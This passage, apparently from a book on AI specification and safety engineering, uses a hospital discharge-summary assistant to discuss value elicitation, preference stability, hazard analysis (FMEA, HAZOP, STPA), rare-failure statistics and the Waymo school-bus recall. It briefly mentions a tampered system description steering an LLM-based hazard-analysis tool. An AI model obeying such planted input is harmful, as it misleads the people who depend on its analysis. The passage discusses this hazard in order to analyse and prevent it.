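Klingefjord and colleagues went furthest in asking people to compare values. A chatbot interviewed 500 Americans, each about one of three difficult requests, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion. It asked what they would pay attention to when answering, and summarised each person's value on a card. Participants then read short stories in which someone moved from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow between the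 two values for that situation. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows.

They found the leading values with PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, which gives an arrow more weight if it comes from a high-ranking value. A value common among women who had considered an abortion rose in this ranking as more people took part, though it slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. Eighty-nine percent of participants thought their own value was ranked fairly.

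The graph contained only one small cycle, which the researchers ignored. This is weaker evidence of harmony than it seems. The 85 values form 3,570 possible pairs, and the 100 arrows cover less than 3 percent of them, so a cycle had few chances to appear. A language model also wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, which may have swayed people. If the hospital's three groups voted on their three values without changing their minds, the arrows would form the same cycle as before. Klingefjord and colleagues say that their process cannot resolve cycles, and suggest separate personalised models or a vote.

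These projects led to others. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) still recommends the moral graph over voting on preferences, and predicts that voting would divide people on a question like the one about abortion. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) builds on the focus-group approach to test health chatbots, and includes subject experts alongside community members. The largest recent exercise by a developer, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), involved around 1,000 people and followed the company's pilot studies.

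About 1,000 people in 19 countries each read five to twenty requests to a model, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their choices. OpenAI had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's published account of how its models should behave. People agreed with that ranking about 80 percent of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the changes proposed in response and rejected or postponed others.

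Ranking whole answers makes people choose, but it doesn't show what they thought they were giving up. OpenAI gives the example of erotica, which participants judged without having to consider children's safety or emotional reliance on the model. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it is still investing in collective alignment.

| Project | What participants judged | What came out | What happened to conflicts |
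|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Single statements | Principles | The model had to resolve them |
| Konya and colleagues | Objectives | Objectives, and rules by experts | A formula gave objectives equal weight |
| Bergman and colleagues | Sample conversations | Rules | Participants settled a few in discussion |
| Klingefjord and colleagues | Pairs of values in a situation | A graph of values | Participants compared some pairs; the researchers set the cycle aside |
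| OpenAI | Four answers to a request | Rankings and reasons | Staff decided what to change |

Many people have therefore approved principles, but far fewer have said what they would give up to uphold them. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) still see a significant gap between agreed principles and requirements that can be checked.

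### Do people stand by their answers?

If the hospital does ask its panel to choose between drafts for the woman with kidney damage, it would want the panel to choose the same draft next week. Boerstler and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of consistency in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* by repeatedly asking people the same questions about which patient should receive a kidney. They found enough instability to warn that AI tools built on models of people's moral preferences could make decisions that conflict with those people's values.

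Keswani and colleagues also interviewed people about kidney allocation, and their findings suggest why answers might change. Participants gave different weight to the same facts about a patient and used rules of thumb to simplify hard choices. Some changed their minds, and some weren't confident in their decisions. A questionnaire that records only which patient someone chose would miss all of this.

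Someone who thinks two patients have almost equal claims may choose one on Monday and the other on Friday without making a mistake, and lose little either way. This instability matters more when a narrow vote becomes a permanent rule. Suppose nine panel members vote five to four for the readable draft, and each has a 15 percent chance of answering differently next time, independently of the others. The majority would then reverse about 35 percent of the time, compared with about 2 percent after a vote of eight to one.

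The hospital can check this easily by repeating a few of the questions after two weeks, in a different order. If people keep their answers, it can treat the vote as a preference. If they don't, it should record that the panel found the drafts nearly equal and choose on other grounds, such as which draft is easier to check. Such changes differ from criteria drift because people are judging the same drafts again on a different day.

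### Working out trade-offs from decisions

People may also describe their trade-offs wrongly. Psychologists can infer them from decisions instead, using a method called policy capturing. They show someone many cases that differ in a few known ways, record the decisions, and calculate how much weight the person gave each feature. The predictors that Spangher and colleagues trained on votes and prizes are based on a similar idea.

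Suppose a ward doctor chooses between two drafts sixty times. The drafts differ in how long they take to read and how many minor details they leave out. The analyst gives each draft a value,

V = −(a × minutes) − (b × details left out)

and assumes that the doctor chooses draft 1 over draft 2 with probability 1/(1 + e^−(V₁ − V₂)). A computer finds the a and b that best fit her sixty choices. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.3, she would accept three missing details to save one minute. Given a two-minute draft with four details missing and a four-minute draft with none, she would choose the shorter one about 65 percent of the time.

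Before the exercise, she had said she would give up at most one detail to save a minute. Policy-capturing studies often find differences like this between what people say and how they decide, and in particular that people believe they consider more factors than their decisions depend on. The number from her decisions is tempting to a designer because it comes from behaviour and looks objective.

The formula describes the weights she used, but the hospital still has to decide whether to adopt them. She may have chosen short drafts because she was tired, in which case the weight on minutes measures her workload. The same formula might give a minute twice as much weight if it were fitted to her choices at the end of a shift rather than in the morning, even though patients' need for detail doesn't change with the time of day. If the hospital built the end-of-shift weights into the assistant,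 it would make a staffing problem part of the specification. Her stated limit of one detail may be a better guide to what she would defend to a patient.

Observing people at work has the same weakness and another. The hospital's software records which drafts ward doctors edit or sign, but family doctors read the letters elsewhere, and patients make hardly any decisions that the software could record. Weights inferred from these records would put brevity first and show no conflict, because two of the three groups are missing from the data. Observing family doctors and patients as well would reveal their weights too, but would return the hospital to the circular problem it started with.

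Still, decisions are useful evidence in a discussion. The analyst can show the doctor both numbers and ask which she stands by. She might say that three details is too many when one of them is a blood result. The team would then know that the formula should not have treated all details alike.

### Testing whether the specification leaves a choice open

A team can also search the written specification for trade-offs that nobody has settled. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested AI developers' published specifications by generating many scenarios in which a model could not satisfy two legitimate principles at once. They gave the scenarios to models from several companies and looked for the scenarios on which the models disagreed. Strong disagreement tended to indicate problems in the specifications, such as contradictory or ambiguous principles.

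Disagreement between models may mean that the specification doesn't settle a trade-off, but it may also mean that one model failed to follow a clear rule. Models that learned from similar material may also all favour the same value when nothing in the specification supports it. Someone still has to read the specification alongside the scenario to see whether it gives an answer.

The hospital could do a small version of this by hand. Its twelve requirements make 66 pairs, and for each pair someone could try to invent a patient for whom the assistant can't meet both. For example, if a patient starts fourteen new medicines, the one-page limit conflicts with the requirement to give a reason for each. Two doctors then decide separately, using only the specification, what the draft for that patient should contain. If they disagree, the team has found a trade-off to settle.

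Checking requirements in pairs will not find every conflict. A specification could rank brevity above completeness, completeness above readability, and readability above brevity, so that none of them comes first when all three conflict. Twelve requirements make 220 sets of three, too many to work through by hand, so the team would have to start with those that involve the most serious harm. The team can use this kind of stress test to find where it needs a decision, but not to settle who should make it.

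### Deliberation or an accountable decision

Some of the disagreement may be about facts. Konya and colleagues imagine a woman, Alice, judging a chatbot's answers to someone in a health crisis. She wants the person to survive, but she has no medical training and may choose the more harmful answer. Her choice reflects both what she wants and what she predicts. At the hospital, ward doctors may rank the brief draft first partly because they believe family doctors never read past the first page. The team can test this belief by asking twenty family doctors to use long and short letters and seeing what they miss.

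One way to deal with the remaining difference in values is to have the groups talk. In *Position*, a paper addressed to machine-learning researchers, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue that deliberation changes preferences instead of just counting them. They cite studies of citizens' forums in which people learned more about the issue, revised their views when they saw evidence, and became more willing to accept results they hadn't wanted.

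A small change in one group's ranking can break the cycle. Suppose a patient tells the ward doctors that she kept taking ramipril because she couldn't understand her letter. The ward doctors still prefer the brief draft, but they now rank the readable one second and the complete one third. No group has changed its first choice, yet the readable draft now beats the brief one with the votes of family doctors and patients, and the complete one with the votes of ward doctors and patients.

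The same example shows how much a facilitator can influence the result. If the meeting had opened with a ward doctor describing fifteen unsigned letters at the end of a shift, the family doctors might have moved brief up to second place, and brief would then have won. To limit this influence, the facilitator can have each group present one case before any discussion begins, and vary the order of the groups between meetings.

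Deliberation also takes time. Enríquez and colleagues note that citizens' assemblies usually have only 50 to 200 members. Public meetings favour people with free time and confidence, and tend to leave out shift workers, such as the hospital's night nurse. Enríquez and colleagues hope that language models can summarise thousands of contributions, but admit that the summaries often underrepresent minority views. Their evidence comes mostly from public policy debates, so it is uncertain how well it applies to AI specifications.

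Experts are the main alternative, since they know things that most participants don't and can consider effects that no single case reveals. When OpenAI's staff reviewed the public's suggestions, they asked whether a more permissive rule could allow mass manipulation, which people ranking four answers had no reason to think about. A pharmacist at the hospital could point out that a missing blood result is harmless for most medicines and dangerous for a few.

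*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) examines arguments for and against letting stakeholders, rather than experts, decide. Experts can be biased, and people often know what is good for them better than experts do. A large group may also judge better than a few specialists. Condorcet's theorem shows that if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows. But ward doctors who trained together don't judge independently, and the theorem assumes there is a right answer. Experts could also vote among themselves and claim the same advantage.

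The more important argument is that when reasonable people disagree about values, nobody can justify imposing a set of values by proving it correct, but giving everyone affected a say might justify it. Steingrüber and Baum reply that an AI system's values don't coerce people who can easily use a different system. This defence is weak in the hospital case, because a patient gets one discharge summary and can't switch to another assistant. She therefore has a stronger claim to a say than someone choosing between chatbots.

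They also raise difficulties for the democratic side. The voting rule itself needs a justification, and people may reject it. What everyone can agree on may be too little to guide a system, as with the public principles that Huang and colleagues collected. Somebody then has to add to it, which brings back the problem of imposed values. Experts can handle moral uncertainty by giving each moral view a weight and choosing the option with the highest weighted total, but someone still has to choose the weights.

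Steingrüber and Baum conclude that neither the people affected nor experts are likely to be enough alone, and favour a mixture. In one version they describe, the people affected say which considerations matter, and experts can then add any that are missing or veto particular ones. *Positive Alignment* (2026) gives a reason to keep the public involved: a model's principles then rest on the judgement of a wider community instead of a small team of engineers.

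For the hospital, the best arrangement is probably to let all three groups argue about real cases and have one named person, the medical director, decide when they can't agree. She already answers for harm to patients, and staff and patients can challenge her decision if they know she made it. If a formula or a model settles the matter unnoticed, they have nobody to challenge. She should not decide alone, because the ward doctors work for her and she will hear their complaints about slow drafts sooner than patients' complaints about unreadable ones.

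Her decision should go into the specification as a case, with its cost:

- Case: The patient has more than six changes to her medicines, and the draft will not fit on one page.
- Decision: Put a plain list of changes first, then the reasons. Send the blood results to the family doctor on a separate sheet.
- What this gives up: Ward doctors need about four minutes to check the draft instead of two.
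- Who decided: The medical director, after the groups failed to agree. The ward doctors objected.
- When to look again: If more than one draft in ten goes out without a proper check.

An entry like this settles much less than a general rule such as "readability comes before brevity", which the same people might refuse to apply to a patient with one new tablet. It also records what the ward doctors have lost and why, so if the extra two minutes lead them to sign drafts unread, they have grounds to reopen the decision.

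## How are rare failure cases found?

The medical director can decide how to handle a patient with many medication changes because such patients are common on the wards. A patient whose record of a penicillin allergy disappears with a temporary file may turn up only a few times a year. The rarer a failure is, the less likely an observer is to see it, though many people who build software would say that such a failure surfaces only when someone watches the system in use.

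### How long would an observer have to wait?

Suppose the temporary file spoils one summary in 10,000. If each summary has the same probability p of failing, independently of the others, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n summaries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The hospital writes 200 summaries a day, so this failure happens about once every 50 days.

| Summaries read | Days' output | Chance of at least one failure |
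|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.5 | 5% |
| 5,000 | 25 | 39% |
| 10,000 | 50 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 150 | 95% |

An analyst who reads 500 summaries during her fieldwork will almost certainly miss the error. Even if she reads a summary that contains it, she may not notice, because "no known allergies" looks like a normal entry. If she would notice only one such error in five, she needs to read about 150,000 summaries, or two years' output, for a 95 percent chance of catching one.

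Even if the silent trial of 600 discharges turned up no missing allergies, the true failure rate could still be as high as one in 200, which at this hospital is one patient a day. This limit is the highest failure rate p that would still produce n summaries without a failure 5 percent of the time, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

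Common failures can be found by reading a small sample. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that Asgari and colleagues studied 12,999 sentences from clinical notes written by language models and found that 1.47 percent contained something with no basis in the original data. At that rate, someone who reads about 200 sentences has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one invented statement.

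Observers are more likely to catch a rare failure if they know when to look. In the workshop example, the missing paper charts caused four failures a year, each following one of the twelve nights when the prescribing system was shut down. Someone who checks summaries on a random morning has about a 1 percent chance of catching a failure, compared with one in three on the morning after a shutdown. To choose those mornings, the analyst first has to learn about the shutdowns.

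Short fieldwork therefore misses most rare failures, just as workshops do. To find them, the hospital also needs structured analysis of how the system could fail, tests that deliberately create the dangerous conditions, and years of monitoring.

### Working out how the system could fail

Hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways a system and its setting could combine to cause harm. Engineers have used it since at least the early 1960s, when the US Department of Defense applied it to the reliability of its systems (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025, *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*). The main methods start from different questions.

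In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists the ways each step of a process could go wrong. The team scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number. At the step "the assistant reads the allergies from the record", somebody might suggest a failure involving temporary files. The team could score it 9 × 2 × 9 = 162, compared with 3 × 9 × 2 = 54 for letters that run over a page.

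Multiplying the scores can still give a grave hazard a low priority, as the vote did with the night nurse's warning. A failure with the maximum severity of 10 that hardly ever occurs (1) and is fairly hard to detect (5) scores 50, less than the overlong letters. Several of the radiotherapy teams in Hindmarsh and colleagues' review avoided this by also flagging any failure above a set severity, whatever its total score.

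A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, divides a process into steps and applies a fixed list of guide words to each. *Complying with ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434* describes the guide words as a way to identify deviations from expected operation. For the step in which the record supplies a patient's medicines and allergies, the hospital's table might look like this.

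| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| No | No allergies arrive | Staff opened a temporary file |
| Part of | Some medicines are missing | Last night's insulin is on a paper chart |
| Late | Medicines arrive after the draft | The clerk types up the charts at ten |
| Other than | Another patient's data arrives | Two patients share a name |

Anybody can fill in the middle column, but filling in the last one requires the records clerk and the night nurse. The method gives them a reason to speak, but it can't replace them.

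Obstacle analysis, which van Lamsweerde helped to develop, starts by denying a requirement or an assumption. The hospital's argument depended on the family doctor reading the summary before the patient's next dose. The team supposes that this didn't happen and asks why. Perhaps the surgery was closed for the weekend, the patient had moved to another practice, or the patient read the summary first on her phone. The team can then prevent each obstacle, add a requirement to cope with it, or settle for a weaker requirement. The analysis takes little extra work if the team has already written down its assumptions, but it can't be applied to assumptions the team hasn't noticed.

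### From an unsafe action to a requirement

Nancy Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is based on the idea that accidents can happen even when every part works as designed. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) contrasts it with older methods that look for failures of single components. The analyst lists the losses to prevent, maps who controls what and what feedback they get, identifies when each control action would be unsafe, and then asks why that unsafe action might still occur. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* applies these steps to doctors' use of diagnostic AI and considers possible causes such as misleading explanations and too much trust in the system.

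In the hospital, one of the assistant's control actions is marking a draft as ready to sign. STPA covers four ways an action can be unsafe.

| The "ready" mark | Unsafe when |
|---|---|
| Doesn't appear | The patient leaves without a summary |
| Appears | Nobody has confirmed the patient's allergies |
| Appears too early or too late | The clerk hasn't typed up the paper charts |
| Stays too long or not long enough | A new test result has arrived since |

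The team can follow the unconfirmed allergies through to a requirement:

- Loss: A patient dies or comes to serious harm from a medicine.
- Hazard: A signed summary leaves out an allergy.
- Unsafe control action: The assistant marks a draft as ready when nobody has confirmed the patient's allergies.
- How it could happen: Staff open a temporary file and leave the allergy box empty. The assistant treats an empty box as "none", and the doctor sees a normal sentence and signs.
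- Requirement: The assistant marks a draft as ready only if the record shows who confirmed the allergies and when, and the date is later than any linking of files. Otherwise it writes "allergies not confirmed" and asks the doctor to check.
- Test: Link a temporary file to an old file that lists a penicillin allergy. The draft must list the allergy or say that nobody has confirmed it.

Because the unsafe condition is not limited to temporary files, it also covers an allergy form that nobody typed in and a patient who was too confused to answer. The analyst could therefore have reached much the same requirement without imagining an unconscious woman, which is the main advantage of STPA over a scenario workshop.

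The requirement adds an assumption that a name in the record means somebody asked the patient. If the software won't open a temporary file until the name box is filled in, a busy clerk may enter her own name, and the error will return. Doctors may also start to dismiss the warning if it appears on a third of drafts.

*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) emphasises that each requirement should be traceable to a hazard and a loss. The trace helps a developer who later wants to remove an annoying check and needs to know what it prevents.

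### How many real incidents do these methods anticipate?

The length of a hazard list is a poor guide to what it leaves out. One radiotherapy team in Hindmarsh and colleagues' review listed 7 hazards and another listed 594, but they studied different processes and divided them up differently. A team that used two methods on the same treatment listed 132 failure modes with FMEA and 83 unsafe control actions with STPA, along with 472 scenarios that could cause those actions. These are counts of different things, so they don't show which method is better.

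Comparing a list of predicted failures with actual incidents is more informative. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* did this for two antibiotics at a hospital, using incidents that staff had reported between 2006 and 2009. The FMEA teams had identified the type of failure in 13 of the 22 usable reports, or 59 percent. Seven of the nine reports they missed were about omitted doses, which are not an unusual kind of failure. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a British radiotherapy centre had anticipated 25 of 38 incidents in its analysis.

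Both samples are small, and neither process involved AI. Some of the antibiotic incidents may have happened before the analysis, so that study is a better test of coverage than of prediction. Still, the two results are close, and a hospital that expects its first hazard analysis to cover about two-thirds of incidents can plan for the rest. No comparable figure seems to exist for an AI system.

AI teams have been slow to use these methods. Rismani and colleagues (2023) interviewed 30 industry practitioners and found that FMEA and STPA could give their work a useful structure but would be hard to fit into a fast-moving industry. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) wrote that both methods were still rarely adopted for products with machine learning because they depend on experienced experts and take a lot of labour.

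*Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* describes a six-month trial in which hospital staff in children's and adolescent care proposed 19 topics for analysis. They completed eight analyses and dropped seven because participants had no time. Seven of the eight completed analyses concerned a process that was new or had recently changed, which is probably where an analysis is most useful.

Since then, engineers have applied hazard analysis to a wider range of AI systems. *Cascaded Safety Analysis and Test Scenario Generation Techniques for Autonomous Driving* describes how a team applied HAZOP and then STPA to a self-driving bus and turned the results into test scenarios. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a hazard-analysis tool built on a language model. The paper lists hazards such as a report emailed with unresolved validation errors and a tampered system description that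 steers the analysis. The hospital would have similar problems if it used one language model to check another without recording which version did the checking.

### Creating the dangerous condition on purpose

A failure can be rare because its trigger is rare, even though the system handles the trigger badly. If c is the condition and f the failure,

P(f) = P(c) × P(f given c)

Suppose one summary in 5,000 involves a temporary file that somebody has linked to an old one, and the assistant leaves out the patient's allergy in half of these cases. The failure rate is then one in 10,000, and the hospital would need to read about 30,000 summaries for a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure. If it instead created five test patients with linked files, the chance of seeing at least one failure would be 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97 percent.

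Such tests don't always need unusual patients. *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (2026) swapped key terms in radiology reports and checked whether the AI summaries changed to match. When the term named a disease or other abnormality, GPT-5-mini missed 8 percent of the changes and Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed 12 percent. When the term was "suspicious", they missed 24 and 27 of 46 changes, respectively. Newer models may do better, but the method will still be useful because a patient's summary that leaves out "suspicious" reads well by itself, and the tester can spot the error only by knowing what changed in the report.

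It can be hard to decide whether a summary passes. The same researchers compared GPT-5's assessments of summaries with those of two radiologists. On factual faithfulness, GPT-5 agreed with the radiologists about as closely as they agreed with each other, but their agreement with each other was only 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The hospital should therefore choose tests with an answer nobody will dispute, such as whether the allergy is on the draft.

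Deliberate tests can only cover conditions that someone has thought of. They also tend to be simpler than real cases, since a tester who invents a patient with a temporary file may not think to give her two hospital numbers and a misspelt surname as well.

### Incident reports and near misses

Some failures will escape both analysis and testing, so the hospital also has to learn from the ones that happen. A single report from a nursing home or a family doctor can reveal a condition that nobody imagined, which is enough to add a new hazard to the list. In *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops*, safety officers investigated each report and added the problem to the risk assessment if it was new and could expose a patient to unintended radiation. Some staff reported problems that they thought were new but were already on the list, so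 somebody has to check reports against it.

Near misses give an earlier warning. Suppose the faulty allergy line appears every 50 days, and doctors or pharmacists catch it nine times out of ten. An error would then reach a patient only about every 500 days, but staff would see nine near misses over that period. Most of these will go unrecorded if people just correct the draft, so the hospital could have the software log any allergy that someone adds by hand.

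The number of reports about a problem is a poor guide to how often it happens. Suppose the hospital receives twelve reports about slow drafts and one about a missing allergy. A slow draft annoys the doctor who can report it, so perhaps 60 percent of slow drafts are reported. A missing allergy may be discovered weeks later in a nursing home that can't access the hospital's reporting form, and the doctor who signed the letter has a reason to stay quiet, so perhaps 5 percent of missing allergies are reported. At those rates, each problem would have happened 20 times.

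The antibiotic study found signs of this gap. Staff had classed every reported incident as causing no harm or minor harm, while the FMEA teams gave some of the same failures severity scores as high as 8. How often staff reported a failure also had little relation to how often the teams thought it occurred. The teams may have overestimated the danger, or staff may have reported only the milder cases, but the reports don't show which.

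Monitoring software can find failures without relying on people to report them. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) describes a live setting at Guy's and St Thomas' Hospital in London, where clinical staff and a language model both assess AI-written summaries. The study also considers cases where the judging model may be less accurate than the one writing the summaries. For allergies, a plain database search would be safer. It could run every night and flag signed summaries that read "no known allergies" when any of the patient's files lists an allergy. It would cover all 73,000 summaries a year, but would find only that one type of error.

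### The self-driving cars and the school buses

A well-documented case from another sector shows how these sources work together. Texas law requires drivers approaching a school bus with its stop signals on to stop and stay stopped. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly stopped or slowed for school buses and then drove past them.

Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. Its software had long included features to keep the cars from holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved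 off while the bus's stop arm was still out.

On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case of one of its cars driving around a stopped school bus. A media report about an incident in Atlanta that same day led the regulator, NHTSA, to open an investigation on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The Atlanta car had driven around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA noted that Waymo's cars covered about two million miles a week and judged that earlier incidents were likely.

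Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October, and the company updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. A week later, the regulator's head of defect investigations cited 19 incidents documented by the Austin school district and asked in an email whether Waymo planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). On 2 December, Waymo decided to recall 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions.

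Incidents continued after the update. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the NTSB, the US accident investigation board. The car drove past while the stop arms were out. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus.

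In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the remedy was adequate, because most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo said the remedy was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

Waymo certainly knew that its cars had to stop, since the law requires it and they usually did. It also knew the rule about not holding up buses. The failure occurred when the two rules seemed to conflict and the software put the second ahead of the first. The remedy was to prevent it from doing so. It is unclear from NHTSA's documents whether Waymo had never decided which rule should take priority, or had decided and implemented the decision badly. In either case, interviewing more bus drivers would not have helped much.

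The January incident had a different cause. The software asked the right question, but the design relied on the domain assumption that a remote assistant would answer correctly. The November update had addressed one route to the hazard but not this one. An analyst using STPA would treat the assistant's "No" as a control action and look for the conditions that make it unsafe. Those conditions are easy to identify, though much easier in hindsight, and a self-driving car has a great many control actions to analyse.

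Unlike the school-bus fault, some of Waymo's other recalls began with difficult road conditions. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* describes one that followed an encounter with a flooded road in April 2026, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns freeway construction zones. A list of hard driving situations might well include both. School buses are common, so the rare part of that fault was a combination of conditions inside the software.

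The case also shows that finding failures depends heavily on who is looking for them. *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* (School Transportation News) reports that Austin's school district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024. A district without cameras would probably have recorded far fewer incidents. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had counted nine incidents since May 2025. If any of those happened before the August release, Waymo's explanation can't account for them.

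Waymo argued that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. It told CBS News, in *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, that its cars safely handled thousands of encounters a week, and pointed to more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers in Austin. These totals can't be compared without knowing how many buses each group met, but Waymo's weekly figure suggests that the fault was rare. If its cars met 2,000 buses a week, 12 citations in about seven weeks would be about one for every 1,200 encounters, and an observer who rode along for 100 encounters would have had about an 8 percent chance of seeing a cited violation. The real failure rate was probably higher, since many violations never lead to a citation.

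A clean record is also evidence only about the version of the software that produced it. The August release changed how the cars predicted traffic, which made an old feature dangerous. After such a change, n in the rule of three goes back to zero. When the hospital updates the assistant's model or instructions, it should rerun every test, including those for linked files and paper charts, even if the update was only meant to improve the wording.

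### Scenarios written by language models

Lack of time stops many hazard analyses, but a language model can list hundreds of possible failures in an afternoon. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) asked four language models for additional failure modes of the Radiation Planning Assistant, AI software that plans radiotherapy. Experts had already analysed the software twice, and the second analysis alone had listed 290 failure modes.

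The models produced 190 candidates. The team removed 44 as vague, implausible or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates, which left 79 that the earlier studies had not listed. Three scored above 125, the risk priority number the team used as its threshold for high risk. The highest, at 360, was users skipping their own checks because they assume the software has already done them. The other two were everyone leaving the checking to somebody else and nobody having the job of checking the outlines the software draws on scans.

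These additions are useful and resemble the unread drafts at the hospital. Two groups of users in South Africa found several of the risks plausible, although they had not encountered most of them in practice. But the experts all had at least three years' experience with the software and guided the models through repeated questions. No group of experts spent the same time thinking without a model, so we can't tell from the study how much the models contributed.

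The models were poor at ranking failures by risk. Their average risk priority number was 110, compared with 36 from the experts, mainly because the models rated failures as more severe and harder to detect. If nearly everything looks dangerous, staff still have to review the whole list themselves.

Human filtering has risks too. The team threw out one candidate, "hesitation to raise concerns or ask questions", which is too vague to act on, but a similar hesitation led the hospital's doctors to hide their unread drafts. Before deleting such an item, a team could ask who might hesitate, about what, and what would follow.

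Short lists are a poor way to find rare failures. Marchi and Corbetta (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Related Risks in Interventional Pulmonology*, asked five models to each rank ten risks of AI in one branch of lung medicine. A list of ten has room for general worries such as overreliance, but a rare failure like the temporary file would probably rank around 80th. It makes more sense to go through the process step by step and ask for several failures at each step.

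A model that generates scenarios has as little information about local practice as one that interviews staff, so the hospital should ask staff what would happen in each scenario. For example, if the prescribing system is down in a scenario, the night nurse can explain how the ward uses paper charts.

*SAFARI* (2026) criticises earlier research on language models in safety engineering for relying mainly on case studies, and tests several models against real hazard analyses from the car industry. This is a fairer test, but a model gets little credit for finding a hazard that the experts missed, because the benchmark is built from the experts' analyses.

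The hospital could run a more direct test with its own incidents. It would pick ten from its private files, since a model may have read about public ones in training, and give the model only documents written before they happened. A group of staff who didn't know about the incidents would work from the same documents for the same number of hours. If the model and the staff each listed six of the ten, with only three in common, the two lists together would cover nine, and the hospital would have good reason to use both.

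## What should happen when the specification is silent?

However many hazards the hospital lists, its AI assistant will eventually draft a letter for a patient whom no rule covers. The team can decide in advance how the assistant should behave in such cases.

### Contracts have gaps too

Two companies that sign a ten-year supply contract can't foresee everything that might happen, and negotiating a clause for every event they do foresee would cost more than it is worth. Their contract is therefore incomplete. If a dispute reaches court, a judge may add a missing term. English judges have traditionally asked whether both sides would have answered "Oh, of course!" if a bystander had suggested the term during the negotiations. Most gaps never reach a court, because companies in the same trade largely agree on what is reasonable.

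Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, who works on law and economics, applied this argument to AI in 2018. People who give an AI system a goal leave gaps for much the same reasons as companies do, but nothing guarantees that the system will fill them as law and custom would. *Law Informs Code* (2022) builds on their argument by treating the goal as a contract between a person and the system. The contract can't be complete, because no training covers every combination of situation and action that the system will meet in use. Its advantage over a contract between companies is that a hospital, for example, has no reason to hide its wishes from its own software, whereas companies often hide their preferences in negotiations for fear of weakening their position.

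A newly hired doctor would not write "mass in left lung" in a letter that the patient will read before anyone has spoken to him. Her contract doesn't mention this, but she has her training, her colleagues' example and the prospect of an angry phone call to guide her. An AI assistant drafting the same letter has its training text, its developer's general rules, any hospital policies it can open, and perhaps a set of old letters. These sources can conflict. Medical textbooks recommend breaking bad news in person, but the old letters may name every suspicious shadow, because doctors wrote them before patients could read letters on their phones.

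In *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell argue that every stable group needs some shared way of settling which conduct is acceptable. In a small group this can be custom alone, which newcomers learn by watching what people punish. As groups grow, members disagree more, and they need someone with recognised authority to fill gaps and resolve ambiguities, as a court does. An AI system that works among people therefore needs "normative competence", the ability to notice disapproval, work out which behaviour caused it, and act differently next time.

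They conclude that any attempt to elicit people's values and norms and encode them in an AI system will almost surely fail. In the talk *Alignment is social*, Hadfield (2025) calls static documents such as constitutions insufficient. The argument is theoretical and is strongest against a document that nobody revises. The hospital can revise its specification, and its medical director has the authority to fill gaps, but she can only rule on cases that reach her.

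### Four responses to one patient

A man of 58 comes into hospital with pneumonia, and his scan shows a shadow on the left lung that could be cancer. The ward refers him urgently to the lung clinic and sends him home at four on a Friday afternoon. His discharge summary will appear on his phone as soon as the doctor signs it. The specification requires the draft summary to list everything outstanding and who will follow it up. It has no rule for news the patient hasn't heard yet, and the record doesn't show whether anyone has told him about the possible cancer.

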